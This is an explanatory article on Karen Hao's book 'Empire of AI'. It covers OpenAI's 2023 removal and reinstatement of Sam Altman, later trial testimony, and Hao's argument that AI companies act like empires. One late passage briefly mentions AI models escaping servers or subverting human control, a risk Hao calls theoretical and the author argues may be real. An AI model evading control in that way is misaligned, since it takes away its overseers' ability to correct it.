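# Karen Hao's "Empire of AI" and its account of OpenAI's 2023 leadership crisis

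## What are the book and the excerpt, and how were they reported?

*Empire of AI: Dreams and Nightmares in Sam Altman's OpenAI* is a non-fiction book by the American journalist Karen Hao about OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Penguin Press published it in the United States on 20 May 2025, at just under 500 pages. The British edition is subtitled *Inside the Reckless Race for Total Domination*. On 15 May, The Atlantic published *What Really Happened When OpenAI Turned on Sam Altman*, an article Hao adapted from part of the book.

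The excerpt opens in the summer of 2023 with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, who believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close. AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Hao then describes how Sutskever and three other directors came to remove Sam Altman as chief executive that November, and how Altman returned within days.

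The book has a much wider scope. It covers OpenAI from its founding to January 2025, when Hao finished writing, including the departure of the staff who founded the rival company Anthropic and the scramble that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Hao also reports from far outside the company. In the prologue, which a bookseller published as *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, she describes meeting people in Colombia and Kenya who label data for AI companies, and politicians and activists in Arizona and Chile who worry about the water that data centres use. Her main argument, which she makes in the chapters on this reporting, is that the leading AI companies behave like colonial empires.

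Hao insists that she did not write "a corporate book". In *The True Threat of OpenAI*, a review for The Nation, Deck (2025) partly agrees, finding the argument about empire compelling but noting that it often fades into the background while Hao recounts events at the San Francisco offices. Reformed Journal's *The Rules Don’t Apply. We’re Not a Typical Company* (2026) points out that Hao opens the book with Altman's removal.

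### OpenAI in November 2023

Altman, Elon Musk, Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with the stated aim of developing AI that benefits all of humanity. The research turned out to cost more than donations would cover, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their stake (100 times for the first round), and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had put in about $13 billion by late 2023.

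The charity's directors kept control of the whole organization. They owed their duty to the mission, not the investors, and a simple majority could dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Brockman (the company's president, who chaired the board) and Sutskever. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University. Four votes were enough to dismiss Altman, and Toner later spoke of "all four of us who fired him" in remarks quoted by Fortune (2024). Microsoft had no vote and, according to a 2026 New Yorker investigation reposted on Readwise, learned of the plan moments before the directors acted.

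The bare sequence of events is not in dispute:

- **16 November 2023:** Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo vote to remove Altman. A New York Times account that also ran as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence* puts the length of their video call at 15 minutes.
- **17 November:** The directors tell Altman, and announce publicly that he was "not consistently candid" with them. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive. Brockman resigns.
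- **19 November:** After talks about Altman's return fail, the board picks Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive.
- **20 November:** Microsoft offers Altman and Brockman jobs, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threaten to follow them. Sutskever signs too, and writes that he deeply regrets his part in the board's actions.
- **21 November:** OpenAI announces an agreement to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever leave the board, and D'Angelo stays on with two new directors.

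OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) in October 2025. The original charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it.

### How Hao came to write the book

Hao studied mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked briefly at a technology start-up before turning to journalism. She began covering AI for MIT Technology Review in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. In August 2019 OpenAI let her spend three days with its staff. She told Rogin and Mufson in a PBS interview, *New book ‘Empire of AI’ investigates OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT*, that she was the first journalist to profile the company.

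In an NPR interview on the day the book came out, available in KALW's *Journalist Karen Hao discusses her book 'Empire of AI'* (2025), Hao recalled that when she visited OpenAI, its people were very secretive for a nonprofit that had promised to share its research. Executives also kept telling her that they had to reach AGI first. She could not see how an organisation could pursue that aim and stay open, and she has been asking that question since. Her profile of OpenAI, which MIT Technology Review published in February 2020, focused on this tension. She retells the visit in the book, and the magazine ran that part on 19 May 2025 as "Inside the story that enraged OpenAI".

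The book also grew out of work that had little to do with OpenAI. In 2020 and 2021 Hao worked on a series for the same magazine called "AI Colonialism", about communities, mostly in poorer countries, that supplied the AI industry with data or labour and saw few of the gains. As one example, she told Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, that facial recognition companies had rushed into South Africa and collected images of Black faces at a time when critics were attacking their products for failing on darker skin. In 2022 Hao left for The Wall Street Journal, where she covered Chinese technology from Hong Kong, and by late 2023 she was writing for The Atlantic.

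Hao originally meant to write about the AI industry as a whole. She told Hendrix that she centered the book on OpenAI because she needed something concrete to carry readers through several decades, and because she holds the company responsible for turning AI development into a race. She had her thesis before she had most of her material on OpenAI, and she chose the company partly because it fitted the thesis. This probably affected which scenes she looked for, though it does not make any scene in the book false.

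Hao was already working on the book when the board removed Altman, and was in the middle of an interview when the news broke, according to Big Think. Within days she was reporting on the crisis for The Atlantic and discussing it in Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*. Because of this timing, she could talk to people during the crisis and go back to them over the following year.

### The evidence, and how far a reader can check it

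Hendrix, reading from the book, says it draws on 300 interviews with around 260 people, along with correspondence and documents. About 90 of them were current or former OpenAI employees and executives, and another 40 or so had worked at Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind or the data-labelling company Scale AI. Hao gave similar figures in a podcast transcribed on LingQ, citing over 300 interviews with over 250 people, over 90 of them from OpenAI. The host of another podcast, transcribed on Coconote, said 150 of the interviews were with the OpenAI group.

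All of these figures come from Hao, so their agreement shows only that people have repeated her correctly. They are roughly consistent with each other. If 90 people from OpenAI gave 150 interviews, the remaining 170 or so people gave about 150, slightly fewer than one each. Rounding might explain that, or Hao may have interviewed some people in groups. Roughly a third of her interviewees came from OpenAI, but they gave half of the interviews, which suggests that she interviewed many of them more than once. About half of the people she spoke to worked for none of the companies on the list. Big Think's description of all 260 as people "employed by or close to" OpenAI is therefore wrong, since the total must also include the data workers in Kenya and Colombia and the activists in Chile and Uruguay.

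*Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, a summary on the technology news site Slashdot, describes the excerpt as "based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees", but that figure is for the entire book. Very few people took part in the directors' private conversations before the removal, and most of those interviewed could have known of them only secondhand, if at all.

How much a reader can check varies a lot from one part of the book to another. The reporting from outside the company is the easiest to test, since Hao names many of the people in it and leans on public records. Daniel Pena, a scholar in Montevideo, sued Uruguay's environment ministry to find out how much water a proposed Google data centre would use, and won in 2023. Anyone can look that up. (It was also in this part of the book, in a figure for water use in Chile, that outside readers later found its best-known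 error.)

For events inside OpenAI, Hao relies mostly on unnamed sources. Many of them had good reason to ask for anonymity, because until May 2024 OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Hao also quotes memos and messages from Slack, the company's internal chat service. Readers cannot see the originals, but OpenAI can, and it could easily expose a misquotation. Lawsuits can also make such documents public years later.

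Spoken words are harder to check because Hao reconstructs conversations from what people remembered and from notes they made at the time. A line in quotation marks may be one person's recollection of what another person said months before. For example, the excerpt quotes Sutskever as saying that Altman should not have "the finger on the button for AGI". According to Slashdot's summary, he said this to three board members. Hao's source could have been Sutskever, one of the three, or someone in whom one of the four had confided, and the text does not show which. The source's identity would matter because several of these people had reputations to defend by the time the excerpt appeared.

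Hao sometimes gives a little more detail about a source. For example, she quotes a researcher who, Hetzner (2025) notes in Fortune, was present when Sutskever spoke in a meeting of building a bunker for OpenAI's scientists before the release of AGI. Readers still don't learn who the researcher was or what they thought of Sutskever. I'd put weight on the gist of such scenes and much less on the exact wording.

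### How OpenAI and Altman responded

OpenAI's quarrel with Hao began before the book. Deck reports that the company refused to speak to her for three years after her profile appeared in 2020. The silence had ended by the time she wrote a front-page story for The Wall Street Journal about Kenyan workers who read violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could build a filter for it. She told Hendrix that the company sent her a comment for that story.

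OpenAI also agreed at first to take part in the book. Hao gave her version in an interview with the news site Mashable the day before the book was published. The interview also ran as Creative Collaboration's *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025). She says she told the company that her perspective would be critical and that it would have every chance to challenge her criticisms. During almost six months of talks, she held back from approaching employees and began to wonder whether the offer of access was a way of limiting whom she contacted. When she was running out of time, she started emailing people directly. OpenAI then withdrew an invitation to interview employees at its San Francisco headquarters and declined to cooperate at all. Altman never gave her an interview.

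Hao guesses that the direct emails annoyed the company, and that it felt free to choose among authors because others were also writing about OpenAI. OpenAI does not seem to have publicly given its own explanation.

Shortly before *Empire of AI* was published, Altman wrote on X that several books about him and OpenAI were on the way and that the company had participated in only two, by Keach Hagey and Ashlee Vance. He added that no book would get everything right, "especially when some people are so intent on twisting things", but that these two authors were trying to. Hagey, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, wrote *The Optimist: Sam Altman, OpenAI, and the Race to Invent the Future*, which came out on the same day as *Empire of AI*. Vance's book was still to come. Altman did not mention Hao, but she knew of only three books in all and took the post as advice not to read hers.

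Hao told Mashable that her first reaction was to ask why Altman had done it, since the post made more journalists want to see the book. She also said that losing OpenAI's cooperation made it harder to reflect the company's perspective but pushed her to report more aggressively, which made the book stronger. Both claims seem plausible. The drawback is that her readers get Altman's side of the removal from other people and his public statements.

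*The Optimist* partly fills the gap, because Hagey had the access that Hao lacked. Her account of the removal was still not gentle. A summary of an advance extract, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, describes "conflicts, accusations, and shifting alliances". But Hagey and Hao appear to have relied on many of the same people, so where they agree, they may only be repeating the same source.

OpenAI has said very little since publication. It did not answer NPR's request for comment in May 2025, and when Big Think asked Hao later that year how the company had reacted, she said it "has not responded at all". Neither OpenAI nor Altman appears to have publicly identified a specific factual error in the book or the excerpt. Altman's phrase about "twisting things" is a complaint about motive, not about any checkable scene, quotation or number. The company's silence is only weak evidence that Hao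 got things right, since a detailed rebuttal would have drawn more attention to her book and might have forced OpenAI to discuss internal documents.

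## Why did the board remove Altman, and has Hao's account held up?

Hao writes that the board removed Altman because the executives who worked most closely with him had stopped trusting him. Sutskever and Murati took their complaints to the outside directors, who already had complaints of their own. Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, confirmed most of this account. It also showed that most of the written evidence came from Murati, and that Sutskever passed much of it on without checking it.

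### The story Hao tells

By the summer of 2023 Sutskever was spending half his time on AI safety, after years of working mostly on making models more capable. Geoffrey Hinton, his former doctoral adviser, and another person who knew his thinking told Hao that Sutskever expected AGI very soon. In a meeting with new researchers he began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker", and one of them interrupted to ask what he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," he said. According to the long extracts on Slashdot, he thought governments would badly want the technology and the core scientists would need protection, though nobody would have to enter the bunker. Two other people told Hao that he often mentioned it. The researcher who had interrupted him said Sutskever was one of a group who believed AGI would bring about "a rapture".

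The Atlantic used the bunker line as a headline for the excerpt, and other outlets covered it, including Futurism in *Hunker Down*. The remark is decent evidence of how seriously Sutskever took AGI. It is a weak explanation of why the board removed Altman, because none of the main reasons that Sutskever, Murati and Toner have since given involves a bunker.

Hao puts more weight on a second worry. According to her sources, Sutskever had lost faith that OpenAI could reach AGI, or handle it responsibly, with Altman in charge. He thought Altman's behaviour was slowing research and ruining any chance of sound decisions about safety. Murati had doubts too. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) cites the excerpt's account that Murati told staff she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI".

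These complaints reached directors who had already found, in Hao's words, that Altman "had not been forthcoming with them about a range of issues". One issue was a breach of procedure at the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft committee that was supposed to approve powerful models before release. According to a Chinese business magazine's retelling of the book, 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to watch a Formula 1 race, when Sutskever told him of his removal the day after the vote. Altman asked how he could help and promised to support an interim chief executive, but according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser account, he changed his mind within hours.

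The directors then failed to explain the dismissal. Employees heard about it at almost the same time as the public and started guessing at reasons, including that Altman was running for office. According to a summary of *Empire of AI* on Pedro Doria's wiki, Sutskever, Murati and other leaders would not give substantive answers at a staff meeting. Hao writes that staff feared OpenAI would never fulfil its potential, and that some feared losing the chance to sell millions of dollars' worth of shares. As the company neared collapse, Sutskever "began to plead with his fellow board members to reconsider".

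### What the directors already knew

Hagey's *The Optimist* gives more detail on what the directors had found. Summaries of her account, in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, and in TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's Firing* (2025), include three discoveries:

- Altman told the board that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three new GPT-4 features, when it had approved only one.
- Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the model's release, and Altman did not tell the board. A director heard about it in a hallway.
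- A director learned at a dinner party about the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that carried the company's name but that Altman legally owned.

The India test is almost certainly the breach of procedure Hao mentions. It came up again at the 2026 trial, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists it among the red flags that led to the removal. Microsoft ran the test, so the complaint against Altman is that he kept quiet about it.

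In October 2023, Toner co-published a paper that was more favorable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's. Altman was furious, and Toner said in a 2024 interview quoted by Fortune that he "started lying to other board members" to get her off the board. By then the directors were already discussing whether to dismiss him.

Sutskever later testified that he had found Toner's paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, that he had discussed her departure with Altman, and that he had supported it at least at one point. So Altman was not alone in objecting to the paper. Toner's remaining complaint is that Altman lied to push her out, and the evidence for that is mainly her word.

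Hao, Hagey, the 2024 interview and the trial probably all rely on the same three outside directors, so they may not be independent confirmations. The trial does add testimony from Toner and McCauley. Toner said there was "no one single cause", only a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

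Better support comes from the testimony of Sutskever, the chief scientist, that he had not often dealt with Toner or McCauley in 2023 before he approached Toner about Altman's management. If that is right, he and the outside directors came to distrust Altman largely separately, as Hao's account requires.

### Sutskever's memos and where they came from

Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* is the most useful document on the removal to come out since the excerpt. He said D'Angelo, or perhaps all three outside directors, had asked him for screenshots to back up what he had been telling them. He produced a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman.

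Sutskever sent the memo only to the outside directors, as a disappearing email. He said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman.

Sources differ on two details, though neither changes the substance. Sutskever compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages, personnel documents and commentary, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of the April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Most likely, the 52-page figure covers only the Altman memo and the seventy covers both memos, though nobody seems to have confirmed this. In the same summary, Sutskever makes his "finger on the button" remark to one director, rather than to three as in Slashdot's summary.

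The source of the material matters much more. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She also gave him a claim about why Altman had left his previous job running the start-up investor Y Combinator, which she had heard from another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. He also relied on Murati's word for a claim about Brockman's career, and told OpenAI's lawyer that it hadn't occurred to him to check it with Brockman. The memo named several people the directors might want to talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had spoken to them.

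For an account that centers on safety, the weakest point is the section about GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Sutskever had written that Altman lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior legal executive, thought of sending the model to the Deployment Safety Board. Two years later, Sutskever could not say whether the model had gone through the Deployment Safety Board or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but nothing that changed his view of the episode.

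Murati has since given a firsthand account. In a recorded deposition that jurors watched on 6 May 2026, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) and *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) both report that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth. This appears to be the GPT-4 Turbo episode. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) also quotes her testimony about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

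Murati's testimony makes the charge considerably stronger, since she was the person Altman was talking to, but it isn't a second source, because the memo repeated her account. According to Readwise's text of the New Yorker investigation, she also gave Sutskever material. Reuters reported that Sutskever told the jury he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Two senior executives raising the same alarm must have looked like corroboration to the directors, but much of what they heard from both came from Murati.

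Sutskever did have some direct experience. He said that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another leading researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. This fits Hao's claim that Sutskever thought Altman was holding back research. The memo also included a complaint about indecision rather than lying. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting conditions that Dario Amodei, later a founder of Anthropic, had set when he wanted to run all of OpenAI's research.

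The testimony also conflicts slightly with Hao's chronology. In her account, Sutskever was losing faith in Altman by the middle of 2023, and Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, take the excerpts to mean that the rush of money after ChatGPT had upset Sutskever's plans. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for "at least a year" before the vote. Taken literally, that means he began considering it before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so the boom probably did not cause his doubts, though it may have sharpened them. He had waited because a majority of the board was friendly with Altman, and he saw an opportunity when several directors left in quick succession.

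(Reuters also reported that he had spent about a year gathering evidence. The deposition suggests something less methodical: a year of considering it, then a memo written at the directors' request.)

Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI when he testified, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. His criticisms of Altman therefore went against his own interests, which is a reason to believe them. His regrets about secondhand evidence were more convenient for OpenAI, but the gaps he admitted to are probably real because they are specific and embarrassing.

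### Why the removal failed

Hetzner and Ivanova summarize the excerpt as saying that Sutskever and Murati moved too slowly and failed to win over other executives. Sutskever himself called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. These accounts can both be right, because the directors voted before anyone had checked the memo's claims and then took far too long to give staff a reason. They may also have felt unable to explain, since describing their best evidence could have exposed Murati, whom they had just made interim chief executive.

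Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and nearly 800 of them stood to profit, according to TBPN Digest's summary of Hagey. It is hard to know how much this drove the revolt, since few people would admit to signing a letter for that reason. Hao mentions the share sale alongside fear for the company's future, which seems the right approach. Sutskever denied that he had worried about his own stake.

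Sutskever badly misjudged how the staff would react. Hagey wrote that he expected employees to cheer, but he said under oath that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". He confirmed her statement that he had been waiting for a favourable board. He also said he had never spoken to her, so she must have learned this from other people.

Sutskever's reversal is now fairly well explained. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, as Sutskever remembered it, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but his answer at the time was "definitely 'No'". That same weekend, the directors briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever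 was very unhappy about the idea but remembered the other directors being much more open to it. He told the jury that he signed the letter for Altman's return to try to save the company, which is essentially what Hao had written a year earlier.

Murati's reversal looks stranger, because she had provided so much of the case against Altman. She was the first to sign the staff letter, according to 中国企业家杂志's account of the book. When Altman texted her during those days to ask whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad." In court, she explained her reversal by saying the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Neither she nor Sutskever has said that the original complaints were wrong.

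Altman says he was ready to accept the board's decision that weekend until others fought back. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI #16* that the New Yorker investigation gives a different account, though he finds the rest of the investigation consistent with earlier reporting. According to the investigation, Altman ran a "war room" and told its reporters that his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day.

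### OpenAI's version

After Altman's return, a special committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to a summary of the findings that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

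Sutskever's deposition almost entirely confirms the last criticism. Before dismissing the head of one of the world's most prominent companies, the board should have called Kwon and Lightcap and heard from Altman.

WilmerHale's review reached a narrower conclusion about whether the dismissal was justified than some readers thought. Fortune (2024) reports the conclusion that none of Altman's actions "mandated his removal". The blog post *OpenAI The Board Expands*, written when Altman rejoined the board that month, says the investigation found no wrongdoing anywhere. But conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one, and OpenAI's summary accepted that the old board had acted within its discretion. OpenAI released only a summary, so outsiders cannot see how WilmerHale assessed the India test or Murati's screenshots.

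Altman rejects the charge of dishonesty. At the trial on 12 May 2026 he said that he disagreed with the witnesses who had called him dishonest, and that "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Much of the evidence can be read more mildly, as a result of his management style. Altman has described his way of running OpenAI as "dynamic", with people taking leadership roles temporarily before he hires someone else, and TechCrunch reports that Sutskever and Murati complained of his conflict-averse management. A manager who dislikes confrontation may well make incompatible promises to two people, which could account for the trouble with Pachocki. But dislike of confrontation is a poor explanation for the claims about the three GPT-4 features and the supposed legal advice, where Altman is accused of getting a checkable fact wrong in a way that suited him.

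OpenAI's lawyer also questioned Sutskever about Toner's links to people at Anthropic and about the merger talks, apparently to suggest another motive. Those talks began after the vote, and Sutskever had no direct knowledge of any earlier approach. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict was a win for Altman, but it does not settle whether he misled his board, because the case was about OpenAI's shift away from its charitable origins.

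In *OpenAI #12*, thezvi considered Hagey's account and argued that either the board had a duty to dismiss Altman or its members were lying about what happened. The deposition points to a third possibility, that the directors were sincere but partly misinformed. This applies to the memo's unchecked claims, but much less to what the directors found out for themselves.

### Safety or honesty?

The first reports treated the removal as a fight about safety. Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues, in *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI 'Safety'*, linked it to staff arguments over whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. Hao took a similar view at the time. In an Atlantic article quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in *A tale of two camps*, she and Charlie Warzel called it "a power struggle between the company's two ideological extremes", those who wanted to sell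 AI quickly and those who feared it. Her 2025 account keeps some of that background but focuses much more on Altman's conduct. The new focus is an improvement, and the later testimony supports it.

OpenAI's summary goes to the other extreme and separates trust from product safety entirely. This is accurate in a narrow sense, because nobody has shown that the directors removed Altman over a belief that a particular product was dangerous, and the Startup Fund had nothing to do with safety. But several of the statements the directors had stopped believing were about safety procedure: which features the committee had approved, whether Microsoft's test had bypassed the committee, and whether GPT-4 Turbo could skip its review.

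The complaints about safety and honesty were mostly the same complaint. The outside directors could not inspect OpenAI's models themselves, so they depended on Altman to tell them whether the company was following its own rules. If they could not believe him, they could not do their job. Sutskever also connected the two at the trial, saying that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. If Altman had told the board plainly that two of the three features still lacked approval, the directors might have argued with him about the risk, but they would have had little reason to dismiss him over it.

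## In what sense does Hao call AI companies empires?

Hao thinks the fight over who should run OpenAI matters because a few people were making decisions for everyone else, and her comparison with empire starts from the same complaint. In the prologue, she calls empire the only metaphor she has found that captures what the leading AI companies are. She writes that colonial empires seized resources that were not theirs and made subjugated people work them. They justified this by claiming that they were superior and that they needed to compete with other empires.

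In interviews she has turned this into a checklist. Kuo (2025), in *Why AI Companies Are ‘Modern-Day Empires’*, records five features, while Dessewffy, in *Too early to tell*, a review for the Center for Digital Action, finds four in the book. The longer list simply separates the civilising mission from the race against rivals. The four features, with their AI counterparts, are:

- Empires claim resources that are not their own. AI companies scrape writing, art and personal data from the internet without asking, and take up land, energy and water for data centres.
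- Empires exploit labour. AI companies use badly paid contractors to label data and filter out abuse. Hao also counts the jobs that AI may replace, since OpenAI defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- Empires control the production of knowledge. AI companies employ or fund a large share of the researchers who might otherwise study them independently.
- Empires claim a civilising mission, and warn that a worse empire will win if they hold back. OpenAI promises AGI that benefits all of humanity. Its first rival was Google, and now the companies usually point to China.

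Hao told Hendrix that she used to think of the whole industry as one empire. In the book, she treats each company as a separate empire, because empires have always defined themselves against one another.

Part of Hao's evidence about knowledge is that the companies are secretive. She told Brodsky in *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’* that there is "no visibility into their datasets anymore". She told Bianet that legal and communications departments now review companies' research before publication, and that firms have become harsher with critics since Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who lost her job there in 2020. Hao also thinks the mission is useful to leaders because it is vague. In a passage that Prometheus Root quotes, she writes that they can keep reinterpreting it "to direct the centralization of talent, capital, and resources" however they want.

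### The people who label the data

Hao's most detailed evidence concerns data annotation, the paid work of labelling, rating or writing the material that AI models learn from. In the Pulitzer Center's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), she and Andrea Paola Hernández, a reporter in Venezuela, described how the country's economy collapsed just as demand for labelled data surged. By mid-2018, about 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two platforms, Hive Micro and Spare5, making up three-quarters of each one's workforce.

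Oskarina Fuentes joined another platform, Appen, while studying oil and gas engineering. She moved to Colombia in 2019 and began labelling full time, and for a while she averaged $70 a week, about what a call centre had paid her. Then more workers joined and tasks became scarce. Some weeks she made only $6 to $8, which she couldn't withdraw because Appen had a $10 minimum. Occasionally a task earned her $300 in a few hours, but she had only seconds to claim it. She missed a $100 task while out on a walk, and after that she walked only at weekends. At night she left a browser alarm on loud so that new work would wake her. Appen once suspended her account for "dishonest answers", and took months to restore it even though customer service confirmed that the suspension was an administrative error.

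Appen said it paid above minimum wage. That may be true of time spent on tasks, but it leaves out the hours of waiting. Scale AI, which ran the rival platform Remotasks, said its workers in Venezuela averaged a little over 90 cents an hour. Hernández tried the platform herself and earned 11 cents in two hours, part of which she spent on a tutorial.

Fuentes was still grateful. "I've survived because of this platform," she said, and she hoped Appen would become a more traditional employer that recognised its workers' need for security and health care. At 35, she told AFP that annotators were "like ghosts". *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them* describes how she competed with thousands of others for tasks worth 5 to 25 cents.

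Kenyan workers at the outsourcing firm Sama had to read violent and sexual text for OpenAI's filter and sort it into detailed categories. Some of the text came from the internet, and some came from OpenAI's own models, which the company had prompted to produce the worst text they could. Mophat Okinyi, who worked on sexual content, at one point had a quota of 15,000 items a month.

Accounts of the workers' hourly pay differ. Hao says it was $2, Business Today reports take-home pay of $1.32 to $2, and one worker told TheWrap that he and his colleagues earned about $1. OpenAI told TheWrap that it believed it was paying $12.50. The workers' and OpenAI's figures could both be right if Sama charged OpenAI $12.50 and most of that did not go to the workers.

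Hao contrasts this with the million-dollar packages of AI researchers and says the reason for the gap is "purely ideological". A more ordinary explanation is that few people can do the researchers' job, while a great many poor people can do the annotators'. This doesn't make the wage fair, and OpenAI could easily have afforded to pay more. But it means the gap is weak evidence for what Hao takes it to show, a belief that some people are superior to others.

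### Scaling and the belief in AGI

Hao objects to scaling, the practice of improving models mainly by using more data and computing power, rather than to AI as such. By one measure, she writes, OpenAI's GPT-4 was reportedly over 15,000 times larger than the first GPT model, released five years earlier. In the first part of a Democracy Now! interview, she said OpenAI's executives decided within about a year and a half of its founding that they "had to" scale if they wanted to lead, and she insisted on the quotation marks. She thinks there were other ways to make progress, and that OpenAI's choice then forced everyone else to scale too. When the Chinese company Baidu raced to build its own chatbot, staff who were using AI for drug discovery had to suspend their research and give up their chips.

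It is hard to dispute that OpenAI made a choice, but much less clear that another choice would have produced equally capable models. Hao's main evidence, in Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), is the Chinese model DeepSeek, whose makers reported a training cost of around $6 million when OpenAI was spending hundreds of millions. She says this proved OpenAI wrong about needing hundreds of thousands of chips. But the $6 million left out earlier research and experiments, and DeepSeek is still a large language model trained on an enormous amount of text. It is good evidence that American companies were wasteful, but not that small models could have done the same job.

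Hao attributes OpenAI's choice of scale partly to commercial motives and partly to religious ones. She describes two "quasi-religious" camps in Silicon Valley, the "boomers", who believe that AGI will bring utopia, and the "doomers", who believe that it could destroy humanity. Both expect AGI soon and conclude that people like themselves must control it. When Hao asked a boomer how AGI would feed people who have no food now, he wasn't sure. He eventually suggested cash payouts but couldn't say who would pay them. The doomers, as Hao presents them, start from the idea that human intelligence is just computation. They argue that digital minds would outgrow us because they could share what they learn perfectly, and might then get rid of us. Hao objects that nobody can explain how such minds would gain control of the physical world.

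Some of the behaviour she reports looks religious. Deck's review in The Nation mentions two company retreats at which Sutskever burned a wooden effigy representing a deceitful superintelligence. Altman seems to have fitted in with both camps, since boomers and doomers each told Hao he was one of them. In the same interview, she attributed his removal to the clash between the camps, but her account of lost trust fits the later testimony better.

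Hao had expected all this to be marketing. She told Bianet that she instead found people who had a "visceral fear" of AI killing everyone and had dedicated their lives to preventing it. Executives, she said, then used these sincere beliefs to ward off regulation. This account is more careful than the prologue, where she calls AGI "largely rhetorical".

Dessewffy complains that Hao never seriously assesses whether AGI is technically plausible, so anyone who expects it comes across as naive or manipulative. He points out that some optimists may be extrapolating from progress they have seen. The same objection applies to her treatment of catastrophic risk. She told Kuo that there was "no evidentiary basis" for either camp's claims, and described models escaping from servers or subverting human control as "completely theoretical" risks that distracted Washington from copyright, labour and the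 environment. Companies may well have used the risks that way, but the risks could still be real. The lack of a detailed account of how a disaster would unfold is little reassurance with a technology that nobody has built before.

### The AI she would prefer

Hao wants more small models that each do one job, trained on carefully chosen data with the consent of the people who supply it. Her favourite example is Te Hiku Media, a nonprofit Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand. She reported in Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) that the station had a rich archive of recordings in te reo, the Māori language, and wanted to add transcripts for learners, but few people spoke te reo well enough to transcribe it. A speech-recognition model could have helped, but training one would first require transcribed speech.

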